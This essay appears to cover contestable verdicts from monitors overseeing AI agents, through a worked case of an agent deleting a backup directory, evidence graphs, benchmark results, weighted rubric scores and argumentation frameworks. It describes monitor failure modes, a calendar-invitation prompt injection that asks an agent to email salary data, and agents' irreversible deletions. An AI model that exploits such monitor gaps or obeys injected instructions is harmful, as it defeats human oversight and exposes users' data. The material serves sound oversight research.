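| Verdict and time | Block, 3 December 2026, 14:07 UTC |
| Action judged | Unit 41: command to delete the directory "backups/2026-q1" and everything in it |
| Evidence for the verdict | Unit 41: the command deletes permanently. Unit 38: the engineer asks the agent to free disk space but names no files |
| Evidence against the verdict | Unit 40: the directory listing shows no file newer than 31 March 2026 |
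| Criteria | Irreversible: yes. Authorised: no permission found |
| How the criteria combine | Block only if the action is both irreversible and unauthorised |
| Not seen | Units 1 to 12, cut for length. Contents of the files. Whether another copy exists |
| Rationale | The deletion cannot be undone, and nothing in units 13 to 41 permits it |
| Versions | Deletion rules 4.2, monitor model and instructions of 20 November 2026 |
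| Appeal | The operator's duty reviewer. Cite the unit that the monitor missed or misread |

The engineer gave his permission in unit 3, so he can see from the record that the monitor never received it. If the record had listed unit 3 as evidence against the verdict, he would know that the monitor had read his message and discounted it, and his complaint would be different. The version entries would show him whether the monitor had applied last month's rules.

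The field for evidence against a verdict is the one most likely to be thin. A monitor told to justify its block will tend to return only material that supports the block, and every quotation can still pass the mechanical check. One remedy is to run a second search for anything that would permit the action and record which units it covered. The engineer should also be able to add units himself. Deletions that the monitor allows need records too, because otherwise the colleague who lost her measurements would have nothing to challenge.

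### The Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, automate much of this preparation with a method they call the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. It works on a log or on a repository (the folder of code that an agent produced), and it needs no additional training. Its structure is

$$G=(\mathcal{E},\mathcal{B},\mathcal{S},\mathcal{R})$$

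where the letters stand for evidence units, behaviours, scopes and relations.

An evidence unit consists of an identifier, the original content and its location. In a log, each unit is either a paragraph from one of the agent's replies or a tool call paired with its result. In code, most units are single statements or the opening lines of functions, loops and conditions.

A behaviour groups the units that belong to one activity. For a log, it connects what the user asked for, what the agent did and what the agent reported. For code, it connects a condition, an operation and a result. The behaviour stores references to the units, so several behaviours can use the same unit.

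Scopes group related behaviours, by task in a log and by function in code. Relations connect scopes, such as when a later task refers to an earlier one or one function calls another. Each relation includes the evidence that establishes it.

Programs build the whole graph and lay it out for reading without calling a language model. For a log, they group behaviours by task, keep their order, and mark the latest task as current and the others as history. For code, a program ranks the files by how well they match the task document, and the monitor's language model chooses which to open. A program then finds the functions that the document mentions and adds everything one link away from them in the graph. The language model also makes the final judgement. Because the construction is deterministic, a reviewer with the same log could rebuild the same graph.

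In the backup case, an operator would have to change two of the design choices before the monitor could cite unit 3. The monitor can cite only the agent's replies and tool calls as evidence, while user messages serve as background. The layout also leaves out any user message that belongs to no behaviour, so a permission that the agent never responded to could be missing.

### Results on AgentMonBench

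To test the method, Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench, a software-engineering benchmark of three subsets with 100 examples each. For the SpecGAP subset, they deleted 484 requirements from task documents and left the code unchanged. The monitor had to find behaviour in the code that the document no longer specified. For the SilentSwap subset, they made five changes to the code in each example, so that the code no longer matched its document but still passed its existing tests. They confirmed each change with a separate test that failed only when that change was present.

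FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions in which a user objected to something the agent did. The researchers cut each session just before the objection, and the monitor had to name the decision that the user should have had a chance to confirm. Two human reviewers agreed on 92% to 94% of the reference answers in each subset.

The table gives the scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, first with the plain files or log and then with the graph. All nine metrics run from 0 to 1. An F1 score is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of the monitor's findings that are right and recall $R$ is the share of the reference answers that it finds. The metrics marked with an asterisk come from fixed rules, and the others are averages of scores from two judge models.

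| Subset | Metric | What it measures | Plain | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Semantic F1 | Finding the missing requirements | 0.456 | 0.505 |
| SpecGAP | Question quality | Whether the monitor's questions would settle the requirements it found | 0.923 | 0.959 |
| SpecGAP | Localisation F1* | Citing the code that implements them | 0.501 | 0.569 |
| SilentSwap | Localisation score* | Overlap between cited and changed lines, counted only if the file and function are right | 0.464 | 0.671 |
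| SilentSwap | Localisation correctness | 1 if all five locations are right, 0.5 for three or four, otherwise 0 | 0.428 | 0.570 |
| SilentSwap | Change correctness | 1 if all five descriptions are right, 0.5 for four, otherwise 0 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| FeedbackTrace | Verification point alignment | Naming the same decision as the reference, with half credit for a partial match | 0.480 | 0.493 |
| FeedbackTrace | Evidence support score | Whether the cited units prove that decision directly and fully, with half credit for partial support | 0.533 | 0.585 |
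| FeedbackTrace | Evidence hit rate* | Share of sessions with at least one cited unit in common with the reference | 0.550 | 0.610 |

The graph raised 67 of 72 scores across eight models and nine metrics, including all 24 scores that come from fixed rules. Those 24 are the strongest part of the result because they don't depend on the two judge models, which disagreed in 8 of 48 comparisons about whether the graph had helped.

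It did not improve every score. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got slightly worse at finding missing requirements (0.376 to 0.372) and at asking about them (0.832 to 0.807). GPT-5.6 Terra got slightly worse at naming the decision in FeedbackTrace (0.513 to 0.508) and at supporting it (0.588 to 0.565). Sol became much better at locating the SilentSwap changes, but its score for describing them stayed at 0.598.

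The examples behind these scores all contain something to find, so the researchers tested false alarms separately on three models by adding to each subset 50 examples that called for no disclosure. The graph reduced false alarms in eight of nine comparisons, but for GPT-5.6 Luna on SilentSwap they rose from 52% to 58%. On FeedbackTrace, Luna still raised an alarm in 84% of the sessions that needed none, and a reviewer would soon stop reading such alarms even if the monitor cited its evidence well.

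Long logs make evidence harder to find. For three models working from the plain log, the average hit rate fell from 0.667 in the shortest third of sessions to 0.422 in the longest third, where adding the graph raised it by 0.108. The researchers traced the errors these models still made with the graph and found that the necessary evidence was already in view for roughly 70% to 80% of them on the two code subsets, and for all of them on FeedbackTrace. Better citations may therefore help a reviewer find the monitor's mistakes more than they help the monitor avoid them. AgentMonBench did not test whether people could use the citations to overturn a verdict.

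### When a log is adequate proof

A verdict can only cite what was logged, and agents' own logs leave a lot out. *AgentSpy* (2026) points out that when an agent runs a script, its log records one command but none of the files that the script changes, the servers it contacts or the processes it starts. *AgentSpy* records this missing activity at the boundary between the agent and the operating system. If a clean-up script had deleted the colleague's measurements, she would probably need a record of that kind to prove it.

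The log must also be protected from later editing. A common protection is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short fingerprint calculated from the previous entry, so changing an old entry creates a mismatch with the next one. An operator that controls the whole log could recalculate the chain, which is a good reason to deposit fingerprints with an outside party. These protections don't show that the entries were true or complete when they were written.

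Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that even an intact log may not contain enough information to answer a yes-or-no question about what happened. A record $E$ is sufficient to answer a question $D$ if some procedure $f$ can recover the truth value of $D$ as $f(E)$. No such procedure exists if two histories would leave the same record but the answer is yes in one and no in the other.

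Janssen's example is a company where one agent reads confidential deal documents and another sends messages to a trading desk. Each action is permitted. A plain log records both actions but not whether anything from the documents reached the traders, which is what an investigator wants to know.

For questions like this, Janssen requires the record to classify the events in the question's terms, such as "confidential". Janssen also requires it to include the relation the answer depends on, such as where information came from or whether a permission was valid at the time. In the backup case, the log would have to identify the writer of unit 3 as someone entitled to permit deletions and the directory as one that holds backups. It would also have to connect the permission to that directory and show that nobody had withdrawn it before unit 41.

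Many organisations may be unable to trace an agent's actions to a responsible person. *Authorization Architectures* cites a 2026 survey in which only 28% could trace them to a human sponsor across all their environments.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since a well-organised record can still be false or selective. Part of the argument is also nearly true by definition, because Janssen assumes that the plain log lacks the relevant information. Janssen has planned an experiment in which three panels of experts would work from a plain log, a log with origins added, or a log with origins and classifications, but has reported no results. The bank study by Yun and colleagues offers some support for the point about relations. In the case of the bill, Sonnet named the same record with and without the table, but its answer was a finding rather than a guess only when it had the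 table.

### Naming every reason for a block

Access-control systems, which decide whether a person or program may open a file or use a service, have been refusing requests for longer than AI monitors have. The early systems KNOW and CUE gave structured reasons for refusals. But *EXTree* (2026) reports that such feedback is still rare in systems that decide by attributes, such as a person's role or the type of file.

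A true reason can also be incomplete. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States but has assets above the limit and owns a home. Either fact disqualifies it. A language model correctly explains that the assets are too high but doesn't mention the home, so the family reduces its assets, reapplies and is refused again because of the home.

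Suppose a refusal has independent reasons $R_1,\dots,R_k$, each a set of facts that is enough to justify it, and an explanation cites a set $\Delta$ of facts that the person could change. Changing those facts can reverse the decision exactly when

$$\Delta\cap R_i\neq\varnothing\quad\text{for every } i,$$

that is, when the explanation includes at least one fact from every reason. Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on seven sets of access and benefit rules. Of the explanations that fully stated at least one true reason, 37% left the person with no way to reverse the refusal by changing what they cited. The strongest commercial models gave a usable explanation for 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons, and small open models for 23% to 70%. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised the score of all 14 open models that had room to improve, by 14 to 61 percentage points.

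The study is about people who want to change their circumstances, but the same logic applies to challenging a verdict. The monitor called the deletion irreversible and unauthorised. The rule in the sample record requires both for a block, so unit 3 is enough to overturn the block. The record states how the criteria combine because, if either were enough for a block, the engineer could prove that he had given permission and still be blocked.

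Specific reasons also help a blocked agent continue its work. *MetaPermit* (2026), an access-control system for agents, compared three kinds of refusal in 70 attack cases. After a generic "denied" message, the agent completed the user's task in about a third of the cases and was refused again in 70%. Feedback that named the failed condition improved recovery without weakening security. Arunkumar V concedes that full reasons tell an attacker more about the rules. For benefits decisions, he recommends naming every reason or at least disclosing that there is more than one.

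### Redacting a record without making it useless

*Authorization Architectures* recommends protecting the secrets in a full record by encrypting sensitive fields, restricting access by purpose and managing how long the operator keeps the data. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to email salary data to an outside address. The system refuses because the user authorised the agent only to read the calendar and the instruction came from untrusted text. The stored record hides sensitive arguments but keeps the matched rule and the source of the instruction. The user can then confirm the refusal, approve the action once or narrow the permission.

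Janssen's two requirements are a reasonable guide to what a redacted record should keep. Whether customer data left the company depends on the type of data and the destination, so the record can omit names. A password can be replaced with "credential A" wherever it occurs, so that a reader can still see that two commands used the same one. The record should keep the unit numbers, their order, and the links between findings and units, because a link doesn't reveal the unit's text.

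Every removal needs a mark so that a reader can distinguish a message the operator has hidden from one that never existed. Yun and colleagues also recommend such marks for shortened logs. The program that checks quotations has to run on the original text and store its result before anyone redacts the copy.

If unit 3 contained both the permission and a remark about a colleague's health, the operator could hide the remark without removing any evidence the reviewer needed. But some disputes are about the hidden text itself. If the monitor had blocked an email for containing a password, and the sender insisted that it was a dummy from a training manual, a reviewer would have to see the original, because the placeholder "credential A" would not be enough to decide whether the sender was right.

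## Splitting one score into separately scored criteria

The sample record for the backup deletion contained answers to two yes/no questions, combined by a simple rule. Suppose the monitor had instead returned a single suspicion score of 0.78, and the company blocks anything at 0.6 or above. The engineer may well think 0.78 is too high, but he has no particular claim about the log to dispute. If he sends in his message of permission and the score drops to 0.70, he can't tell whether the message lowered it or the monitor's score just varied between runs.

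### The sum and its margin

An additive score shows what the number consists of. The monitor scores each criterion $j$ from 0 (no concern) to 1 (serious concern). The operator gives each criterion a weight $w_j$, the weights add up to 1, and the total is

$$S=\sum_j w_j s_j$$

The monitor blocks the action if $S$ is at or above a threshold $t$. The margin, $S-t$, is the amount by which the action went over. If a challenge lowers one criterion from $s_j$ to $s_j'$ and leaves the others alone, the total falls by $w_j(s_j-s_j')$, and the block goes away exactly when

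$$w_j(s_j-s_j')>S-t$$

A challenge can at best lower a criterion's score from $s_j$ to $s_j'=0$, so challenging criterion $j$ alone can reverse the verdict only if $w_js_j$ exceeds the margin.

In the backup case, take $t=0.6$ and three criteria. The total is 0.78 and the margin is 0.18.

| Criterion | Weight | Score | Contribution | Total if this score falls to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.42, allowed |
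| Lack of authorisation | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.46, allowed |
| Effect on others | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.68, blocked |

If the engineer can prove that he named the directory when he gave his permission, the authorisation score falls to 0.1 and the total to 0.50, which lifts the block. Any authorisation score below 0.35 would have been enough. Proof that nobody else uses the disk would not lift the block by itself, because the total would still be 0.68 even if the third criterion contributed nothing.

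That proof could still matter when combined with a second correction. Once the total is down to 0.68, lowering irreversibility from 0.9 to just under 0.7 would overturn the verdict, although neither correction is enough alone. A reviewer who considers each objection separately and rejects it as too small would get this case wrong.

Setting a score to zero also differs from removing the criterion. If the company drops "effect on others" and rescales the remaining weights to 0.5 each, the total rises to 0.85, because that criterion had the score most favourable to the engineer. The same choice comes up whenever a monitor cannot assess a criterion. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source framework for scoring text against a rubric, or written list of criteria. The AI judge can mark a criterion as one it cannot assess, and whoever runs the framework decides whether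 to skip that criterion, count it as zero, give partial credit or treat it as failed. A verdict record needs to state which option was used, since that choice alone can move a case across the threshold.

The colleague who wants to show that the monitor wrongly allowed a deletion has to raise the total. With the engineer's permission on record, the total is 0.50, which is 0.10 below the threshold for a block. If the colleague proves that the directory held her only copy, the third score can rise from 0.5 to 1, which adds exactly 0.10 to the total. The deletion would stay approved if the third score were any lower than 1.

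### Vetoes and overlapping criteria

A veto rule would protect her better. It blocks an action if a single criterion reaches its own limit $v_j$, whatever the total:

$$\text{block if } S\ge t \ \text{ or } \ s_j\ge v_j \text{ for some } j$$

With a limit of 0.9 on effect on others, her case no longer depends on the last decimal place. But a limit of 0.9 on irreversibility would keep the engineer blocked even after his total falls to 0.50, so he would also have to overturn that veto, perhaps by showing that a second copy of the backups exists. Each veto is an independent reason for the block, like the two grounds on which the housing applicants were ineligible, so the record should list every veto that applied as well as the total.

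A large weight does not make a criterion a strict requirement. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 2,593 expert-written criteria for grading research reports written by AI agents. Mandatory criteria have weights of 4 or 5, positive or negative, and optional ones have weights of at most 3. All of them go into the same sum, so a report can fail a mandatory criterion and make up the points elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a total of 60% might mean a dangerous gap in the essentials or only a lack of polish.

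Overlapping criteria cause a subtler problem, because one mistake can raise more than one score. Suppose the company splits authorisation into "no permission in the log" and "outside the task", each with a weight of 0.2, and the monitor scores both at 0.8 because it missed the same message. The total is still 0.78. If the engineer challenges only the first score and gets it lowered to 0.1, the total falls to 0.64 and the block stands. Correcting both brings the total to 0.50, as before. The engineer has proved the same fact in both cases, but the outcome depends on how many scores the reviewer thought to change.

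Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubric research, note that a flat weighted sum treats criteria as independent when many of them depend on one another. A second copy of the backups, for instance, ought to lower both irreversibility and the effect on others. An appeal should therefore apply a proven fact to every criterion that relied on it, and for that the record has to link each piece of evidence to all the criteria it affected. (Argument graphs can represent such links formally.)

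### Reason codes in credit scoring

Lenders have long had to explain additive scores to the people they turn down. On a traditional credit scorecard, an applicant gets points for each item, such as 30 for ten years at one address or 12 for two. The lender adds up the points and compares the total with a cut-off. After a refusal, the lender reports a few reason codes, which stand for short statements such as "length of residence".

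To choose which reasons to give for denying credit, the lender can use either of two methods accepted by the official commentary to Regulation B. It can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or just above the cut-off, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

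The comparison changes which reason ranks first. In the backup case, irreversibility contributes most to the total (0.36, against 0.32 for lack of authorisation). But suppose the deletions that the monitor allows average 0.85 on irreversibility, 0.1 on lack of authorisation and 0.3 on effect on others. Subtracting those averages from the engineer's scores and multiplying by the weights gives 0.02, 0.28 and 0.04. Lack of authorisation is now the principal reason, which is a more useful answer because nearly every deletion is irreversible.

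Reason codes rank the factors but don't show how far the applicant was from passing, so an applicant can disprove the first reason and still be well short. Reporting the margin fills this gap. Scorecard points are easier to check than a monitor's scores, because anyone with the recorded fact and the fixed table they come from can verify them. A monitor's 0.8 for authorisation usually comes from a language model's reading of the log, so the sum is easy to check but each of its inputs is still a judgement.

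### Yes/no answers and graded scales

An operator can make the judgement on each criterion easier to dispute by asking the monitor a yes/no question. A reviewer can check whether the log contains a permission, but would find it hard to argue with much confidence that a score of 0.8 should have been 0.6.

Sharma and colleagues compared three-level and two-level marking on 303 reports, which three commercial research agents had written for 101 tasks. Three AI judges (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and nine human experts supplied the reference answers. The judges' agreement with the experts, measured as an F1 score averaged over the possible answers, was between 0.53 and 0.57. It rose to between 0.72 and 0.76 when the researchers merged "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied".

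They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad ones. That seems too strong, because the binary figures come from merging two of the three answers and so don't show how the judges would handle a plain yes/no question. Random guessing among equally common answers would also score higher with two categories (about 0.50) than with three (0.33), and the judges beat those figures by similar amounts.

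In a smaller test in *Autorubric*, most errors on graded criteria were off by one level. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the only yes/no criterion, and 38% to 58% of the time on four graded ones such as helpfulness. On those four, it was within one level of the reference 85% to 93% of the time. Because only one criterion was yes/no, the difference in exact matches could be due to what that criterion measured rather than its format.

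In a weighted sum, a grade that is off by one level has a fairly small effect on the total. On a five-level scale from 0 to 1, one level is 0.25, so at a weight of 0.4 it moves the total by 0.10, which is less than the engineer's margin. A wrong yes/no answer on the same criterion moves the total by 0.40 and would reverse the verdict. So it makes sense to use yes/no questions for facts that can be checked in a log, such as whether a permission exists, and grades for matters of degree, such as how badly a deletion would affect other people. Rao and Callison-Burch give similar advice.

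### Scoring criteria together or one at a time

A monitor can score all its criteria in one request or score each in a separate request. The argument for separate requests is the halo effect, in which a rater's opinion on one criterion influences their scores on the others. A monitor that has found a deletion unauthorised might then overrate the harm to colleagues, leaving the engineer with two inflated scores that have the same cause.

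It is unclear whether AI judges show more halo than people do. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured halo in essay scores from 12 AI judges. In the comparison planned in advance, the judges on average showed more halo than the pooled human raters, though they exceeded the planned margin only narrowly. A second analysis, which calibrated judges and humans jointly on two sets of essays, found less halo in the judges. Their median halo was 0.19 on the first set, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and 0.37 on the second, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. The paper concludes that halo comparisons across different calibrations, including its own planned one, are uninterpretable.

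Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared the two procedures in September 2026. Three fast, cheap models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) judged 5,003 text-criterion pairs from nine human-labelled datasets, including essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. In the first run, each request contained one criterion. In the second, eight days later, each request contained the whole rubric, and the models still gave a separate answer for each criterion. Neither run produced a single overall score.

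Accuracy clearly differed in 4 of the 27 comparisons. On essays by language learners, giving the model the whole rubric raised accuracy by 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini. It lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on answers to questions from a Reddit forum, and Gemini's by 4.5 points on assistant replies. Only the two gains remained significant after the main correction for multiple comparisons, and even with its gain, Gemini matched the human grade on just 36% of the essay criteria. Separate requests cost about 1.8 times as much with Luna and Gemini. On this evidence, an operator could reasonably choose between the two methods on price.

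Individual answers changed more than those accuracy figures suggest. Between the two runs, Luna changed its answer on 24% of the combinations, Gemini on 12% and DeepSeek on 23%. But when the researchers repeated identical whole-rubric requests for a tenth of the texts, 14%, 7% and 12% of the answers changed, respectively. An operator who reviews a disputed criterion by rerunning the same monitor may therefore reverse the answer by chance. The engineer whose score drops after he sends in his message should ask what happens to the score when the company reruns the monitor without the message.

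### Agreement among judges and with people

Scoring criteria separately shows where judges disagree, which a single overall score would hide. In another *Autorubric* experiment, Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash check reports by three research agents against 931 yes/no criteria. The judges gave the same answer 78.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which puts chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1, was 0.53. The judges disagreed on about 28% of the criteria about critical analysis, but only 14% to 15% of those about enumeration and depth.

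Agreement looks much better when judges rank whole systems. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) used three AI judges to rank 16 chatbots on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. When each judge gave every reply a single score from 1 to 10, the two judges that differed most agreed on 7 of the 16 ranks. When the judges marked replies against yes/no criteria instead, that number rose to 14. It rose to 16 after the researchers removed about a third of the criteria, including those that every chatbot passed and those on which a bottom-ranked chatbot beat the top two.

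Some of that last step is due to the filter, which used the same chatbots and judges. The larger step from 7 to 14 did not depend on the filter. Still, a ranking averages thousands of answers, so errors largely cancel out, which doesn't help an engineer disputing one block. All three judges agreed on only 83.8% of the individual answers that remained after filtering.

An operator might try to raise agreement among judges by rewriting the criteria they interpret differently. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tried this in October 2026 with five judges from three companies. They split existing rubrics into 75 smaller criteria and found those the judges disagreed on most. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite those criteria, using the judges' conflicting answers and reasons but no human labels. As a control, they had an equal number of other criteria rewritten in the same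 way.

On a set of news summaries, the rewriting raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The control rewriting produced little of that gain. Agreement with human experts did not detectably change (−0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and chatbot dialogue, neither kind of agreement met the standard for improvement set in advance. Merely presenting the rubric as a list of smaller criteria slightly lowered agreement among the judges on the summaries and the medical conversations.

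Rewriting criteria can also reduce agreement with people. Sharma and colleagues found that short examples inside the criteria raised agreement by one to three points on yes/no answers, but when a language model expanded the criteria, agreement fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. Han and Kim told their editor not to add new requirements, which may be why they saw no such drop. A company that rewrites its rules until its monitors agree has not shown that they agree on what the engineers and managers meant.

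Judges can agree because they make the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also tested Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for the permitted answers and writes no explanation. Rao and Callison-Burch checked how the three language models had answered on 84 of Jev's most confident errors. They gave the same wrong answer in 96% of cases, compared with about 50% expected if their errors had been independent. A second model may therefore be poor at reviewing the first, even if it works quite differently.

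### When judging the whole works better

None of this shows whether splitting a judgement makes it more accurate. Chen and colleagues warn in their survey that it sometimes doesn't, citing Zhang's finding that judges assessing an answer as a whole do better when completeness matters. The result of Zhang's experiment is more useful than the survey's summary suggests.

In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave AI judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked them whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partially or not at all. In one dataset, ASQA, half of the candidates were copies of the reference, and the rest contained only about half of its answers. One instruction told the judge to split the candidate into claims and check each against the reference, a second told it to assess the candidate as a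 whole against a short rubric, and a third told it to split the reference into claims and check whether the candidate covered each one. The table gives each judge's accuracy over 400 candidates.

| Judge | Splits the candidate | Judges the whole | Splits the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% |

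Splitting the candidate answer did worst because a list of its claims doesn't include what the answer left out. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete answers this way, and 87% when it worked from the reference. In a smaller check, explicitly mentioning completeness in the first instruction did not close the gap. On a different dataset, where the bad answers were common misconceptions, splitting the candidate was at least as accurate as judging it whole.

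The labels in this experiment were designed to reward strict completeness. Zhang also labelled 60 candidates by hand, more leniently, and on those the order flipped: splitting the candidate came out slightly ahead and splitting the reference came last. This was a small sample labelled by one person, but it fits the broader result that the best thing to split depends on what the verdict is supposed to mean.

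A monitor does the equivalent of splitting the candidate when it checks whether each of the agent's commands is allowed. Suppose the engineer had told the agent to copy the backups to a second site, verify the copy and then delete the originals. If the agent skipped the verification, this check would find nothing wrong, because every command the agent ran was permitted. A monitor that checks for each of the three required steps would detect the missing verification.

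Some judgements may not split into criteria at all. Chen and colleagues report that in JudgmentBench, a test on expert legal work, scores built from criteria had a rank correlation of only 0.150 with the true quality order, compared with 0.908 for choosing the better of two documents. However, a monitor rarely has two versions of an action to compare, and a preference stated without reasons would be as hard to challenge as an unexplained score.

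These experiments used essays, answers, reports and chat replies, so they are only indirect evidence about monitors of agents. An operator can't assume from them that a decomposed score will be more accurate. Its more dependable benefit is that the engineer can challenge a specific part of it. He can dispute the 0.8 for authorisation with a single message, and he can use the margin to check beforehand whether winning that point would be enough.

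The operator can also find out which criteria its monitor handles badly. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 open-weight models with human graders on 103 criteria for German students' answers in economics and medicine. The models passed a statistical test for replacing a human grader on 90 of the criteria. The researchers tried 523 prompt configurations, and picking the best ones may have inflated the result. Even so, a university would know which 13 criteria to leave to people, which it could not have learned from overall grades.

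### Contesting the weights and the list of criteria

Unlike a wrong score in one case, a weight affects every case the monitor judges. A complaint about a weight therefore has to go to whoever writes the rules, as does a complaint about a bad criterion. If the monitor's vendor set the weights, the company itself has to complain to the vendor.

The engineer would gain little from this route. The weights add up to 1, so the total is an average of the criterion scores and can't be lower than the lowest of them. Only his score for effect on others, 0.5, is below the threshold. If the other two criteria share the remaining weight equally, effect on others would need more than 71% of the weight to lift the block, and no sensible company would agree to that.

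The colleague has a much better case. If her criterion had a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.2, with 0.35 for each of the others, a score of about 0.84 would have been enough to block the authorised deletion of her data. She had no part in setting that weight of 0.2 and may not know it exists. An auditor or a staff representative is better placed to raise the point, since either could collect several such cases.

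They could also ask for evidence that each criterion tracks real harm. Chen and colleagues describe a study that compared rubric criteria with a business's conversion rates. Some criteria predicted the rates well and others hardly at all, and including the poor predictors weakened the overall score. A company could run the same comparison against its record of incidents, though serious ones may be too rare for a clear result.

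Publishing the weights makes gaming easier, but withholding them would probably prevent little of it once the company discloses the scores and totals, because an engineer could work out the weights. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch had no weights for a set of chemistry exam questions, so they estimated them by regression from the teaching assistants' marks. For three of the four questions, the estimates explained at least 98.5% of the variation. Exact scores and totals make this easier still, since three sufficiently different verdicts would let an engineer solve for all three weights.

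Some good objections concern something that no criterion measures. Suppose the disk was about to fill up and take down the company's payroll system. That is a strong reason to allow the deletion, but none of the three criteria measures the harm of blocking it, and no correction to the scores or weights would account for that harm. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that any fixed, finite set of criteria completely fails to track some possible objective. The proof doesn't show how often this happens in practice, but it is a good reason for the appeal form to accept grounds outside the criteria.

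## Recalculating a verdict when a challenge succeeds

A weighted sum has no term for the payroll outage, so it can't count the outage as a reason to allow the deletion, however good that reason is. In a graph of arguments, a reviewer can add a reason that nobody foresaw, and a fixed formula then recalculates the verdict. In another approach, a language model extracts yes/no facts from the log and a logic program uses them to decide the verdict, so anyone can work out beforehand how correcting a fact would affect it.

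### Arguments for and against a block

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework consists of arguments, attack and support links between them, and a base score from 0 to 1 for each argument, which is its strength before attacks and supports are counted. A rule then calculates each argument's final strength from the base scores and links. A common choice is DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), introduced in 2016.

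DF-QuAD combines an argument's attackers into one number and its supporters into another. For strengths $v_1,\dots,v_n$, the combined strength is

$$F(v_1,\dots,v_n)=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-v_i)$$

or 0 if there are none. This is also the formula for the probability that at least one of several independent events happens. If the argument's base score is $v_0$, the combined attack $v_a$ and the combined support $v_s$, its final strength is

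$$\sigma=\begin{cases}v_0-v_0\,(v_a-v_s) & \text{if } v_a\ge v_s\\ v_0+(1-v_0)(v_s-v_a) & \text{if } v_s>v_a\end{cases}$$

In the backup case, suppose the claim is "block this", its base score is 0.5, and the company blocks whenever the claim's final strength is above 0.5. The argument that the deletion cannot be undone supports the claim with strength 0.8, and the argument that the engineer had asked the agent to free disk space attacks it with strength 0.6. The support is 0.2 stronger than the attack, so the claim's strength rises to $0.5+0.5\times0.2=0.6$ and the monitor blocks the deletion.

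The engineer adds the argument "the user named this directory", which the reviewer scores at 0.7. The combined attack becomes $1-0.4\times0.3=0.88$. That is 0.08 more than the support, so the claim falls to $0.5-0.5\times0.08=0.46$, which lifts the block. Any score above 0.5 for the new argument would have lifted it, and the engineer could have calculated that before filing the challenge.

Arguments can also attack other arguments. If a manager replies that someone has since moved current files into the directory, and the reviewer scores the reply at 0.5, the engineer's argument drops from 0.7 to 0.35. The combined attack on the claim then falls to 0.74, and the claim rises back to 0.53. This restores the block, and the engineer can see that he has to answer the manager's reply.

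*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures an argument's influence by cutting its link and recalculating the score. Before the manager's reply, cutting the engineer's new argument would put the claim at 0.60, and cutting the older one about disk space would put it at 0.55. Either cut would restore the block, so the challenge needed both arguments to succeed, even though the older one had failed to prevent the block by itself.

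### Argumentative language models

In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write and score these arguments in order to judge whether a claim was true. The model writes one argument for the claim and one against, then outputs its confidence in each as a base score. A deeper version adds one argument supporting and one attacking each of those two. DF-QuAD then calculates the claim's final score from the base scores, and the claim counts as true if that score is above 0.5.

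The experiments used seven main models and 500 claims from each of three sets, which covered common misconceptions, multi-step reasoning and medical exam questions. GPT-4o was also tested on the medical set. The table gives the accuracy of two of the models with the shallow version. In the last column, the claim's base score is the model's confidence in the claim instead of a neutral 0.5.

| Claims and model | Direct answer | Stated confidence | Step-by-step reasoning | Arguments, neutral start | Arguments, estimated start |
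|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions, GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Multi-step, GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Medical, GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Medical, GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

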